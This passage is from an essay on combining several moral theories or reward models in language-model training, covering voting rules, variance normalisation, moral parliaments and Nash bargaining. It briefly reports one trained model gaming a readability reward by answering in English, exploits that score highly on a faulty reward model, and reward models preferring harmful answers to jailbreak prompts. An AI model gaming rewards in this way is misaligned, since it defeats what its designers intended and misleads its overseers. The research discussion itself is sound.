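C now wins by 7 to 6, although no model has changed its score for A or C. All three models rank C above the near-copy, but only two rank A above it. Removing B altogether would have made A the winner, by 2 points to 1. Elections rarely have near-identical candidates, but a language model that samples 16 responses to one prompt may easily produce several that differ by only a few words.

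The same thing happens in a trolley problem if the agent can flick the switch either left or right. MacAskill and colleagues fix this by giving each option a size, so that splitting an option splits its size. An option's score is then the total size of the options ranked below it minus the total size of those ranked above it. If A and C each have a size of 1/3, and B and its near-copy each have a size of 1/6, A and C tie again.

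Someone still has to decide which responses count as copies. An engineer could avoid this by using the policy's probabilities as the sizes. The Borda rule would then rank each response by its chance of beating a random response from the policy, averaged over the reward models. But the choice between A and C would still depend on how often the policy produces B, which changes during training.

Ranking each option among all conceivable options would keep its rank from depending on which options are available. MacAskill and colleagues tentatively reject this approach, partly because nobody could work out where an option falls in such a ranking. They accept that withdrawing a losing option can change the winner.

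### What a pooled reward model counts

An engineer who trains one reward model on everybody's comparisons is already using a Borda count, as Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved. They study *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the rater's income or the instructions the rater was following. Given unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by

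BC(a) = (1/N) Σ P(a preferred to b), summed over the N responses b.

This is a response's average chance of winning a comparison, and it ranks responses in the same order as Borda points do. Suppose each model in the running example matches the preferences of a third of raters, and raters always pick the response they prefer. The pooled reward model would score A and C equally, even though two thirds of raters prefer A to C. If the engineer added near-copies of B to the training data, C would score higher than A.

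The count can badly harm a minority with a lot at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. The pooled reward model learns to leave the grants out, which spares the majority a little reading but deprives low-income students of information that matters a great deal to them.

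Borda count and average utility rank responses the same way if the hidden differences between raters have the same distribution for every response. Otherwise the rankings can differ, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone. They also show that a Borda count is equivalent to converting each rater's utilities to percentiles and averaging them, which reduces the influence of extreme utilities.

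Researchers tested the effect of hidden context on a public dataset in which raters judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. They then gave reward models pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness half preferred the harmful answer 52.4% of the time, and one trained only on the harmlessness half did so 3.7% of the time. The model trained on both halves preferred it 25.1% of the time, because a harmful answer can gain enough reward for helpfulness to score higher overall.

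Voters can often manipulate a Borda count by ranking a strong rival last. MacAskill and colleagues aren't worried about this when the voters are moral theories, because the decision-maker knows what each theory recommends. But Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that human annotators have an incentive to misreport their preferences to influence the reward model.

### The median

The *median rule* sets a response's reward to the middle score in the ensemble, or to the average of the two middle scores if the number of models is even. In the running example the medians are 12 for A, 4 for B and 5 for C, so A wins. If fewer than half of the models are faulty, the median stays between the lowest and highest scores from the sound models. The median also respects dominance, because raising every score raises the middle one.

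Unlike the minimum rule, which lets one model's low score rule out a response, the median ignores a single low score, so A would still win if model 3 scored it at −1,000. If the median is weighted by credence, any theory with more than half the credence determines every choice, so Alice goes out to dinner however many children the nets would save. The median also requires level comparability. Subtracting 20 from all of model 1's scores changes the medians to 0 for A, 4 for B and 5 for C, which makes C the winner.

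An engineer can use other quantiles in the same way. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that predict a distribution of scores for each response, to represent the disagreement in the data. Ranking responses by the 1st percentile of that distribution made their best version prefer harmful answers less often, in 13.4% of cases. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model trained on the same data.

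### Equal variance and equal say

The Borda rule ignores the size of the gaps between options' scores, even when theories provide it. Suppose one theory scores three options 10, 9 and 0, and an equally credible theory scores them 0, 90 and 100 in a different unit. All three options get the same Borda score, although the second option is nearly the best on both theories.

Ted Lockhart proposed stretching each theory's scores so that all theories have the same lowest and highest scores. The second theory's scores become 0, 9 and 10, and the middle option wins. But this gives too much influence to theories that put most options at the extremes. MacAskill and colleagues describe someone who is almost certain of a utilitarian theory but has a little credence in an absolutist theory that forbids lying. The utilitarian scores run from forcing 10 billion people to live in agony up to saving 10 billion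 lives. If the ranges match across all possible acts, a single lie is as bad under absolutism as forcing 10 billion people to live in agony is under utilitarianism. She therefore couldn't lie to a murderer to save her family, even if her credence in absolutism were one in a hundred million.

*Variance voting* matches the variances instead. From each score it subtracts the theory's average over the options, then divides by the theory's standard deviation. With Cᵢ the credence in theory i, and μᵢ and σᵢ the mean and standard deviation of its scores Wᵢ, the total for option a is

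V(a) = Σ Cᵢ · (Wᵢ(a) − μᵢ) / σᵢ.

A theory that puts most options at its extremes has a large standard deviation for its range, so dividing by it shrinks the range.

Equalizing variance is meant to give every theory equal say before credences are applied. A theory that scores all options equally has no influence on the choice, so we can measure a theory's influence by how far its scores are from being equal. If the three scores from model 1 (12, 4 and 5) are coordinates in space, the nearest point with equal coordinates is (7, 7, 7), at a distance of √38, or about 6.2. For model 3 the distance is √62, or about 7.9. With a fixed number of options, this distance is proportional to the standard deviation, so equal distances mean equal variances. This argument depends on using straight-line distance, and adding up the absolute differences instead would lead to a different rule.

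MacAskill and colleagues find a second argument more convincing. Suppose nobody knows how an agent will divide her credence among the theories. The theories have equal say if slightly increasing the credence in any one of them would improve the expected choice by the same amount, measured by that theory's rescaled scores. Only equalising the variance achieves this.

For the running example, the rescaled scores are as follows.

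| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.40 | 1.40 | −1.10 | **0.57** |
| B | −0.84 | −0.84 | −0.22 | −0.64 |
| C | −0.56 | −0.56 | 1.32 | 0.07 |

A wins, although it ranks last under the variance penalty. The relevant variances here are those within each column of the original scores: 12.7 for models 1 and 2, and 20.7 for model 3.

Near-copies of B can't change the winner here, but near-copies of an option can in other cases. In one of MacAskill and colleagues' examples, two theories both have a variance of 54. When the agent splits one option in two, the variances become 59.2 and 66.2. Assigning a size to each option solves this problem too.

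In *Fixed-Sum Choiceworthiness Distribution in Maximizing Expected Choiceworthiness*, Leicht (2023) proposes instead dividing the same fixed total among the options for each theory, as in an election where voters can spread several votes as they like. Leicht argues that this gives theories equal say while still allowing their stakes to be high or low. The method needs scores of zero or more, and its result depends on where zero is set. If an engineer divides one point per model in proportion to its scores in the running example, C beats A by 1.21 to 1.14. If the engineer first subtracts each model's lowest score, A beats C by 1.78 to 0.96. This is a serious drawback for reward models because the Bradley-Terry formula leaves the zero arbitrary. Variance voting gives the same result wherever zero is set.

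### Trolley problems in a grid world

Ecoffet and Lehman turned these ideas into training algorithms. In their grid worlds, a trolley moves one square per step towards X people, where X varies from 1 to 10. The agent can divert the trolley by standing on a switch, and in some versions it can also stop the trolley by pushing a large man onto the track. The table gives the choiceworthiness of each outcome.

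| Problem | Outcome | Utilitarianism | Deontology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | Switch, harming 1 person | −1 | −1 |
| Classic | Do nothing, harming X | −X | 0 |
| Double | Push the large man | −1 | −4 |
| Double | Switch, harming 2 people | −2 | −1 |
| Double | Do nothing, harming X | −X | 0 |
| Doomsday | Switch, harming 1 person | −1 | −1 |
| Doomsday | Do nothing, harming X | −X | 0 |
| Doomsday | Trigger doomsday | −300 | −10 |

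They first showed why a plain average is unreliable here. Changing deontology's −1 in the classic problem to −10 leaves its preferences the same but greatly changes what the averaging agent does. Variance voting gives the same result with either number.

Their other algorithm, *Nash voting*, trains a separate agent for each theory. At every step, each agent votes for or against the available actions, using up a limited budget as it does so. The action with the highest credence-weighted vote total wins. Each agent learns to vote to best serve its theory, and training aims for a Nash equilibrium, where no agent could do better by changing only its own votes.

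Ecoffet and Lehman use credences to scale the votes and give every theory the same budget. Scaling the budgets instead could bring back the problem of counting theories. Suppose a vote uses up budget equal to the square of its size, and utilitarianism has 60% of the budget and deontology 40%. Utilitarianism can cast √0.6 ≈ 0.77 votes and deontology √0.4 ≈ 0.63. If deontology splits into two versions with 20% each, together they can cast 2 × √0.2 ≈ 0.89 votes and outvote utilitarianism.

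In the classic problem, the stakes didn't affect the outcome of Nash voting. Each agent spent its whole budget on its preferred action, so the theory with more credence won whether X was 2 or 10. When the agents had to make two decisions on one budget, without knowing the second X in advance, they saved votes if the first X was small, so the stakes began to affect the outcome.

Variance voting responded to the stakes even with a single decision, because Ecoffet and Lehman average the variance over all the situations the agent encounters. Utilitarianism's gap between the two options therefore still grows with X after rescaling, whereas rescaling each situation separately would make every theory's gap the same size. If we treat each episode as one choice between two actions, their formula gives utilitarianism a standard deviation of about 2.6 and deontology 0.5. With equal credences, the agent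 should flip the switch once X exceeds about 6.2.

The double problem tests compromise. Switching is neither theory's top choice, but both rank it second when X is more than 2. At X = 5 the two theories' scores have the same variance, so with equal credences one can add them, which gives −5 for pushing, −3 for switching and −5 for doing nothing. Variance voting chose switching when the credences were close. Nash voting almost never did, because the agent with slightly more credence could impose its top choice. When Ecoffet and Lehman trained the voting agents without telling them which theory they were competing against, the agents could plan less precisely, and switching sometimes won the vote.

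Variance voting did worse in the doomsday problem. Neither theory ever recommends triggering doomsday, but including the option greatly increases the variance of utilitarianism's scores, which shrinks the rescaled gap between harming 1 person and harming X. The agent therefore did nothing in many cases where it would otherwise have flipped the switch. By the same simplified calculation, the credence in utilitarianism needed to flip the switch at X = 10 rises from about 37% to about 78%. Nash voting was unaffected. Deleting options that every theory rejects would solve this example, but the problem would return if the agent had even a tiny credence in a third theory that favored doomsday.

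Another experiment put a guard in front of the large man, whom the agent had to lie to before it could push. With a standard learning method, the agent often lied and then didn't push. The method calculated the utilitarian scores as if utilitarianism would also win the vote at the next step, where deontology usually outvoted it. Ecoffet and Lehman fixed this by learning each theory's scores from what the compromise policy would actually do next.

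These results illustrate how the rules work more than they measure performance. Each comes from a single training run, and Nash voting was often unstable. In the unstable cases, Ecoffet and Lehman chose the plot they judged closest to equilibrium.

### Normalising each reward within a group

Since 2025, engineers training language models on several rewards have adopted a very similar formula to variance voting. After GRPO normalises the rewards within a group of sampled responses, the results, called *advantages*, determine how strongly training pushes the policy towards or away from each response. With several rewards, the usual approach is to add them first and then normalise the total. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, instead normalise each reward within the group and then add:

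advantage of response g = Σ (Rᵢ(g) − meanᵢ) / stdᵢ.

This is variance voting with equal credences, where the options are the sampled responses. Unlike Ecoffet and Lehman's method, it calculates the standard deviation separately for each prompt.

Ichihara and colleagues prove that, if K rewards are uncorrelated and the group is large, normalising each reward separately gives each a correlation of 1/√K with the advantage. Without separate normalisation, the correlation is proportional to the reward's standard deviation. Two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5 would then have correlations of about 0.20 and 0.98, so the first would have little effect on training. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn symbolic music into programs, gives the same reason for normalising rewards separately, noting that a high-variance reward can dominate regardless of the weights the engineer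 intended.

In one experiment, Ichihara and colleagues trained small models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. The readability scores varied more. With ordinary GRPO, a Llama model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually answered in English, scoring 0.99 out of 1 for readability on one example. GPT-4o-mini, acting as judge, preferred this model's translations to those of the untrained model only 35.6% of the time. When each reward was normalised separately, the figure was 68.8%.

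Adding rewards before normalising them also discards information. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) consider two responses and two rewards that are each 0 or 1. If one response earns nothing, GRPO gives the other an advantage of 0.71 whether it earns one reward or both. Their method, which also normalises each reward separately, gives it 0.71 for one and 1.41 for both, then rescales the totals across the whole training batch. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves that GRPO can't distinguish responses whose rewards have the same sum, and *LightningRL* (2026) reports that separate normalisation leaves fewer pairs of responses with nearly identical advantages.

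Liu and colleagues found modest gains over GRPO. On a test of software tool use, a model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 32.8% accuracy over five runs with their method, against 30.2% with GRPO. Results were more mixed in mathematics, where the second reward was for short answers. Their method beat GRPO by 2 to 6 points on AIME, a hard competition, but GRPO was slightly ahead on several easier tests with the larger models.

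Giving the rewards equal influence over each update also didn't give them equal influence over the result. Brevity was much easier to learn than correctness, so the models learned it first, at the expense of correctness. Halving the weight on brevity made almost no difference, so a weight in this formula doesn't work much like a credence. Liu and colleagues had more success when they rewarded brevity only in correct answers. On AIME, this raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of answers over the length limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) objects that normalising and adding rewards still weights them implicitly, and that conflicting rewards still interfere with each other during training.

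Normalising within each group also exaggerates small differences. If a reward model scores 16 responses between 8.00 and 8.01, dividing by the standard deviation gives those differences as much influence as another model's differences between scores of 0 and 10. If 15 responses pass a length check and one fails, the penalty for failing is nearly four times as large as it would be in an evenly split group.

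MacAskill and colleagues recommend variance voting only for theories that share no unit. The agent should rescale theories with a common unit together, to preserve their relative sizes. Readability and translation accuracy have no common unit, so it makes sense to normalise them separately. Five reward models that differ only in their random seeds may well share a unit, and normalising them separately would then erase real differences in how strongly they favour a response.

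## Parliaments and bargaining

Under the voting rules above, each theory's ballot follows from its scores or ranking, without negotiation. In 2006 the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested a moral parliament, in which each theory gets delegates in proportion to the credence placed in it, and the delegates bargain before they vote. Bostrom developed the idea with Toby Ord but published only a brief, informal sketch. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) gave the first full account.

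### How the parliament decides

Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams, and lentil curry. She has 40% credence that only human welfare matters, which favours the pie because she would enjoy it most. She has 30% credence that pigs matter but clams don't, which favours the linguine, and 10% that all animals matter, which favours the curry. The remaining 20% is in a rule against ever eating pork, which permits the other two dishes. My Favourite Theory selects the pie, and My Favourite Option selects the linguine. Newberry and Ord expect a parliament to settle on the curry, because no delegate would strongly object to it.

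Newberry and Ord prefer *proportional-chances voting*, in which each delegate casts one vote and an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. A party with 51% of the seats can't impose its choice, and every vote changes the odds, so even a large party has a reason to bargain with small ones. However, an option with hardly any support might win. Newberry and Ord therefore have the delegates negotiate and vote as if a lottery will decide, but the option with the most votes wins. Real politicians would notice the deception, but these delegates are imaginary, so their beliefs can be stipulated.

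Dividing utilitarianism into ten versions doesn't change the utilitarians' total number of votes. The method also doesn't compare scores across theories, so a theory doesn't get more seats because it assigns enormous stakes to a decision. If several decisions come up together, though, delegates can give way on one they consider minor in return for votes on another.

Some of the parliament's judgments can form a cycle. Suppose three equally credible theories rank the options A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two thirds of the delegates then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Newberry and Ord call this a major theoretical defect but think it is nearly unavoidable, citing Nick Beckstead's proof that any approach to empirical uncertainty must be reckless about tiny chances of huge gains, too timid about large gains, or intransitive.

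### Whether averaging misses compromises

Newberry and Ord argue that averaging favours extreme options. Suppose one theory scores option A at 10 and option B at 1, and another scores them at 1 and 10. A compromise that both theories score at 5 might seem more appropriate than either extreme, but averaging never selects it, because either A or B has a higher average whatever the credences and the exchange rate. A compromise that both theories score at 6 wins only if the two theories have nearly equal weight.

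The parliament may not do better. If the theories have equal credence and the delegates fail to agree, a lottery gives each side an equal chance of getting 10 or 1, which averages 5.5. Delegates who care about their expected score would therefore reject the compromise worth 5 to each side. Unequal credences don't help, because one side would always do better under the lottery. Both sides would accept the compromise worth 6 when each theory has a credence between 4/9 and 5/9, which is exactly when averaging selects it. The parliament would choose the compromise worth 5 only if the delegates disliked risk. Its more secure advantage is that it needs no exchange rate between the theories.

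### The Nash bargaining solution

A parliament gives definite answers only if someone specifies how the negotiations end. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, set voting aside and use a formula from the mathematician John Nash. Let pᵢ be the credence in theory i, uᵢ(a) its expected score for an option or lottery a, and dᵢ its score at the disagreement point, where the parties fail to agree. The *Nash bargaining solution* is the a that maximises

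Π (uᵢ(a) − dᵢ)^pᵢ,

among those that leave no theory below its disagreement score. Despite the name, it is unrelated to the Nash voting that Ecoffet and Lehman tested, where agents spend a budget of votes.

Nash derived the version without credences from four conditions. Rescaling one party's scores must not change the outcome, and neither must removing an option that the parties wouldn't have chosen. Parties in identical positions must do equally well, and no alternative to the outcome may be better for one party without being worse for another. Using the credences as exponents also solves the problem of counting theories, because two identical theories with credences of 0.2 and 0.3 have the same effect as one with 0.5.

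If two theories disagree about which of two options is better, and the disagreement point gives each theory its worst score, the bargaining solution is a lottery that chooses each theory's higher-scoring option with probability equal to the credence in that theory. A third option that scores well under both theories can replace the lottery. For example, if the three options score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.7, 0.7) under the two theories, the third is the solution when both credences are between 0.3 and 0.7.

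When people bargain over a house, the disagreement point is no sale, but nothing fixes what happens when imaginary delegates fail to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest several candidates, including each theory's lowest available score, doing nothing, and the *random dictator* point, where a lottery weighted by credence selects the theory to follow. The solution depends heavily on this choice in the running example, which scores A at 12, 12 and 0, B at 4, 4 and 4, and C at 5, 5 and 11.

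| Disagreement point | Chance of A | Chance of C | Expected score, models 1 and 2 | Expected score, model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictator | 0.67 | 0.33 | 9.67 | 3.67 |
| Starting model that produces A, B and C equally often | 0.46 | 0.54 | 8.21 | 5.95 |
| Always B | 0.38 | 0.62 | 7.64 | 6.86 |

A random dictator would choose A two thirds of the time and C one third. Bargaining can't improve on that lottery, because more A would lower model 3's expected score and more C would lower the expected scores of models 1 and 2. If B is the disagreement point instead, bargaining can raise every model's expected score. If bargaining must end in a single response, the result is C, because model 3 scores A below B.

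With the starting model as the disagreement point, the policy has to randomise. The starting model averages 7, 7 and 5 on reward models 1, 2 and 3. Always choosing A would score below 5 on model 3, and always choosing C would score below 7 on models 1 and 2.

One alternative to Nash's formula, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, gives every party the same fraction of its largest possible gain, which would reduce the chance of A from 0.38 to 0.29 when B is the disagreement point. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes choosing between the two as "a choice of axiom rather than of optimiser".

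### Bargaining or a normalised average

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt compare bargaining with averaging the theories' scores after giving them equal spread, as variance voting does. Neither approach needs an exchange rate between theories, and they often give similar results. For example, Abdullah awards grants and has these four applications.

| Application | Utilitarianism for all species | Utilitarianism for humans only |
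|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease locally | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

The rat experiments are clearly not worth funding, but with equal credences, including them changes variance voting's choice from the disease to the cash. The Nash solution changes in the same way if the disagreement point is each theory's lowest score. Both methods avoid the problem if they calculate the spread or the lowest score only from options that aren't dominated.

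Bargaining is less prone to fanaticism than a plain average, but a bad disagreement point can still produce it. Suppose a commonsense theory with 99% credence scores ordinary charity at 10 and reducing insect suffering at 5, while a theory with 1% credence scores them at 0 and 10. If failing to agree would score −1,000 on the commonsense theory and 0 on the other, the Nash solution spends everything on reducing insect suffering. The commonsense delegates have so much to lose from disagreement that their bargaining position is weak.

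Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also doubt that the Nash solution captures the caution people want. Someone unsure whether to fight poverty or animal suffering may want to split a donation between them. But if the benefits are proportional to the money spent, the Nash solution treats a split as no better than tossing a suitably weighted coin and giving all the money to the winning cause, and few people who like splitting would be as happy with the coin.

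Their main objection is the *problem of small worlds*. Jenny must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to donate $1 million to help homeless people or to reduce the risk of human extinction. She is evenly split between total utilitarianism and commonsense morality, which score the combinations as follows.

| Combination | Total utilitarianism | Commonsense morality |
|---|---|---|
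| Kill one, fund extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, fund extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, fund the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, fund the homeless | −10 | 10 |

Bargaining over both decisions together, in a "grand world", selects the combination that scores 9 on each theory. Bargaining over each decision separately leads to two coin tosses, which have an expected score of 0 on each theory and a one-in-four chance of the worst combination. If the scores share a unit, adding them selects the combination that scores 9 on each theory, whether the decisions are made together or separately. A complete plan for a whole life would remove the inconsistency, but nobody can make one, and any smaller grouping of decisions seems arbitrary.

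In the 2019 draft of *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one version of averaging. The published version (2024) calls whether bargaining is inferior an open question. That seems reasonable, since the coin-toss problem matters little to someone who has to pick a single option, and the small-worlds problem depends on how many decisions they can consider together.

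### A market among theories

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, begin their defence of bargaining with an example about donations. They think someone with 60% credence in a theory that favours deworming and 40% in one that favours soup kitchens should split the money 60:40. Averaging the theories' valuations almost never produces this split. If each charity is five times as good per dollar as the other according to the theory that favours it, averaging gives all the money to deworming.

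Under *moral marketplace theory*, each moral theory's representative owns a share of the money equal to the credence in that theory. If they make no deal, each spends their own share (the disagreement point), and they make a deal only if they all gain by it. Suppose Jane has equal credence in total utilitarianism, which favours funding fertility treatment, and anti-natalism, which holds that having children is wrong and favours funding contraception. If each representative spends half the money, the effects cancel out. Both would rather buy malaria nets than have that happen, so they agree to buy nets.

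Averaging would also buy the nets here, but the two approaches give different results when the credences are less even. In Kaczmarek and colleagues' example, spending everything on fertility scores 10 on total utilitarianism and −10 on anti-natalism, contraception scores the reverse, and nets score 3 on both. With 70% credence in total utilitarianism, averaging puts all the money into fertility, while the marketplace puts about 34% into fertility and 66% into nets. The marketplace uses Nash's product without exponents because the credences already determine each theory's share of the money.

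Some choices can't be divided among representatives as money can, so Kaczmarek and colleagues give each representative a lottery ticket instead. In one case, floodwater threatens 10 giraffes in one mineshaft and 20 canaries in another. Blocking either shaft saves the animals in it and drowns the others, while blocking neither saves 6 giraffes and 12 canaries. Peter Singer's utilitarianism counts the animals equally, and Shelly Kagan's view counts a canary as a quarter of a giraffe. The lottery has an expected value of 15 on Singer's view and 7.5 on Kagan's. Blocking neither shaft has a value of 18 on Singer's view and 9 on Kagan's, so the representatives agree to block neither. A plain average in these units would also favor blocking neither, which scores 13.5, compared with 12.5 for saving all the canaries.

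Sometimes no deal is possible. If someone has 10% credence that they should push a man in front of a trolley to save two others, the lottery then gives a 10% chance of pushing him. One of the three philosophers finds that plausible, and another finds it "wildly unattractive". As an alternative, they propose, like Newberry and Ord, bargaining as if the lottery will decide and then choosing the most likely option.

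The marketplace also requires less of people who have a small credence in a demanding theory. If commonsense morality allows George to buy his dream car but a theory he partly believes requires him to give the money away, he may spend commonsense morality's share of his money on the car, because the demanding theory's representative has nothing to offer in exchange for that share.

Kaczmarek and colleagues answer the problem of small worlds by saying that a person's options are the plans they can decide on now. Jenny can decide on the killing and the donation together, so she should. This gives a principled answer in her case, but it still lets the right choice depend on how much someone can think about at once.

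### Bargaining among reward models

No author has matched each part of a moral parliament with a part of reward modelling, but the arithmetic suggests a way. The lottery corresponds to training a separate policy on each reward model and picking one policy at random for each prompt. This produces an ordinary weighted average of the policies' probabilities, whereas the mean rule produces a geometric mean. The lottery limits a faulty reward model with a weight of 0.01 to 1% of the responses, however high its scores. But it gives no model a veto, so in the running example it returns A two thirds of the time however badly model 3 scores it.

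The starting model is a natural disagreement point, since an engineer can always decide not to train. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* notes that designers usually leave this fallback implicit. With dᵢ as the starting model's average score on reward model i, the bargained policy maximises

Σ wᵢ · log( E[Rᵢ] − dᵢ ).

Adding a constant to one model's scores raises E[Rᵢ] and dᵢ equally, and multiplying its scores by a positive constant adds the same amount to the total for every policy, so neither changes the result. The formula can't be used at the start of training, because every gain is zero and the logarithm is undefined. An engineer first needs another way to find a policy that improves on the starting model according to every reward model.

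A small rise in E[Rᵢ] improves this total in proportion to wᵢ / (E[Rᵢ] − dᵢ), so each training step is like a step on a weighted average that gives more weight to models with small gains. Once policies can randomise, any bargained outcome also maximises some weighted average. Bargaining adds a way to choose the weights and break ties. In the running example, all mixtures of A and C tie when model 3 has a weight of 7/18, and bargaining selects one of them.

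Choosing the weights this way makes a large difference when one model is faulty. In the earlier example, the sound answer scores 8 on every model. The exploit scores 1,000 on the faulty model, which has a weight of 0.01, and 2 on the rest of the ensemble. Suppose the rest bargain as one party and both parties would get 0 if they disagreed. The mean rule selects the exploit, but the bargained policy produces it only about 0.5% of the time. That figure never exceeds about 1.3%, however high the exploit scores on the faulty model.

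Replacing the lottery with its most likely result, as both groups of philosophers suggest, can leave some reward models worse off than they would be without an agreement. With the starting model as the disagreement point, the bargained lottery gives C a 54% chance. An engineer who always returned C would leave reward models 1 and 2 with a score of 5, compared with 7 without an agreement.

The problem of small worlds also arises with reward models, because an engineer can apply bargaining to each prompt separately or to average scores across all prompts. If Jenny's two decisions were two prompts, bargaining over the average would allow a compromise that favored each reward model on the prompt where its scores differed more between responses. The training set provides a ready-made grand world, which a person planning a life doesn't have. But the best response to one prompt may then depend on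 which other prompts are in the set.

### Automated parliaments and negotiated training

Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler proposed an early design for building such a parliament from language models, called the Automated Moral Parliament. It had delegates for deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics, each made of three models: a generator to write an answer, a modifier to revise the other delegates' answers, and an evaluator to score every answer from 0 to 1. Training would reward modifiers for serving their own theory and for winning support from the others. The system would then average each answer's scores, weighted by credence in each theory, and choose the highest-scoring answer instead of holding a vote.

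Ouwerx and colleagues tested only the evaluators. They gave Claude, Bard and ChatGPT 40 examples of answers that people had scored under each theory, then asked them to score 20 more. The squared errors over the 60 scores totaled 2.98, 3.39 and 3.78. When the chatbots gave one score per answer, without the examples, the totals were 4.60, 12.23 and 10.6. This is weak evidence for separate delegates. A single score per answer, set to the average of the three human scores, would have had a total of only about 2.77, so the examples may explain much of the improvement.

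More recent methods build negotiation into training. *Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA* (2026) describes an optimiser for learning with several objectives that calculates its own disagreement point. The objectives first compete until they reach an equilibrium, and the loss on each objective there becomes its disagreement level. The optimiser then maximises the product of the improvements on those losses. The designer doesn't have to choose a disagreement point arbitrarily, but an objective that does well in the competition starts the negotiation in a stronger position.

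Nash-MTL (2022) treats each training update as a bargain between objectives, with no update made if they disagree. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) tested it and eight other methods on language models trained to solve mathematics problems accurately, concisely and clearly. On two versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy fell by at least 10 percentage points from its peak under Nash-MTL and every other method that learned at all. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, Nash-MTL improved all three objectives together. Bargaining over one update resembles bargaining in a very small world, because an agreement that no objective loses by at that step doesn't protect those objectives over the whole of training.

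In *Beyond Compromise*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) deliberately allow temporary losses on individual objectives. Their method measures how much better or worse than expected a response is for each objective, then adds up the results. If the response is worse for one objective but better for the others combined, the method shrinks that objective's penalty, almost to nothing when the others gain a lot. This is closer to letting a majority overrule an objection than to Nash's solution, which never leaves a party below its disagreement score.

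Tan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to be helpful and harmless, and another language model judged the results. Their method averaged 7.49 across the two qualities, compared with 7.03 for GAPO, which combines the objectives' gradients, and 6.18 for Rewarded Soups, which averages the parameters of separately trained policies. With only two objectives, the "coalition" that overrules an objection is the other objective alone, so this comparison provides little evidence about negotiation among many.

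*Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea without training. To imitate a country's moral preferences, its method, DISCA, prompts a model with four personas based on survey data, three for age groups and one for a national profile. It starts from the personas' average preference and searches nearby for an answer that none of them strongly opposes, counting losses more heavily than gains. It keeps the adjustment only to the extent that two separate searches agree.

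On dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare, DISCA brought six of seven models 10% to 24% closer to human preferences in 20 countries, and the seventh, the smallest, 3% closer. Dao-Sy and colleagues switched off one part of the method at a time and found that most of the improvement came from the personas and from a running average of earlier decisions for the same country. The search for an answer acceptable to every persona contributed much less.

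## What reward models disagree about

In the running example, three reward models score response A at 12, 12 and 0. The rules described so far turn those scores into a decision regardless of why model 3's score is so low. Its training run may have gone slightly wrong. It may score honesty while the other two score helpfulness. Or it may predict the preferences of people who don't want responses like A. Engineers would call the three models an ensemble in all three cases, but a rule that suits one case may make little sense in another.

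### Copies, values and people

A typical ensemble consists of copies of a reward model that differ only in their random seed. All the copies estimate how strongly the annotators would prefer one response to another. If two copies disagree, at least one has made an estimation error, and enough extra labels for similar responses should bring them into agreement. When the copies' errors are independent and cancel on average, the mean is the natural estimate, though searching for high-scoring responses is a reason to be more cautious.

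Some scorers disagree because they measure different values. In *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024) trained a model that rates each response separately for attributes such as helpfulness, coherence and verbosity, then combines the ratings in a weighted sum. A response can be helpful but badly organised, so a gap between its helpfulness and coherence ratings isn't an error, and more labels wouldn't close it.

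A gap of this kind can exist without moral uncertainty. Baum and Slavkovik describe a moderation system that must decide whether to remove a post containing the "Napalm Girl" photograph, which shows a naked child and documents the horrors of war. Someone might be sure that the child's dignity and the historical record both matter, and sure how much each matters. That person holds several values but has no moral uncertainty. A weight of 0.7 on the historical record could mean that it makes up 70% of what matters, or that there is a 70% chance that nothing else matters. The mean rule gives the same ranking on both readings. But only on the second is the weight a credence, which ought to change with new arguments, and only then is there a risk of following the wrong theory, which a cautious rule could guard against.

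Combining reward models fitted to different people, such as those in MaxMin-RLHF, is a problem of social choice. If some readers want short film reviews and others want cheerful ones, neither group is mistaken. A variance penalty would then lower the reward of a response that suits one group especially well. Max-min, the Borda rule and bargaining suit this case better because they divide influence among parties who want different things.

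An engineer can also give each person a separate policy instead of aggregating, whereas Alice can't spend her £20 once for each theory. Baum and Slavkovik connect separate policies with the economist Amartya Sen's condition of liberalism, which leaves some matters to individuals whatever the group prefers. If someone thinks nudity is wrong and wants their own phone to block it, a vote among all phone owners would override them for no good reason.

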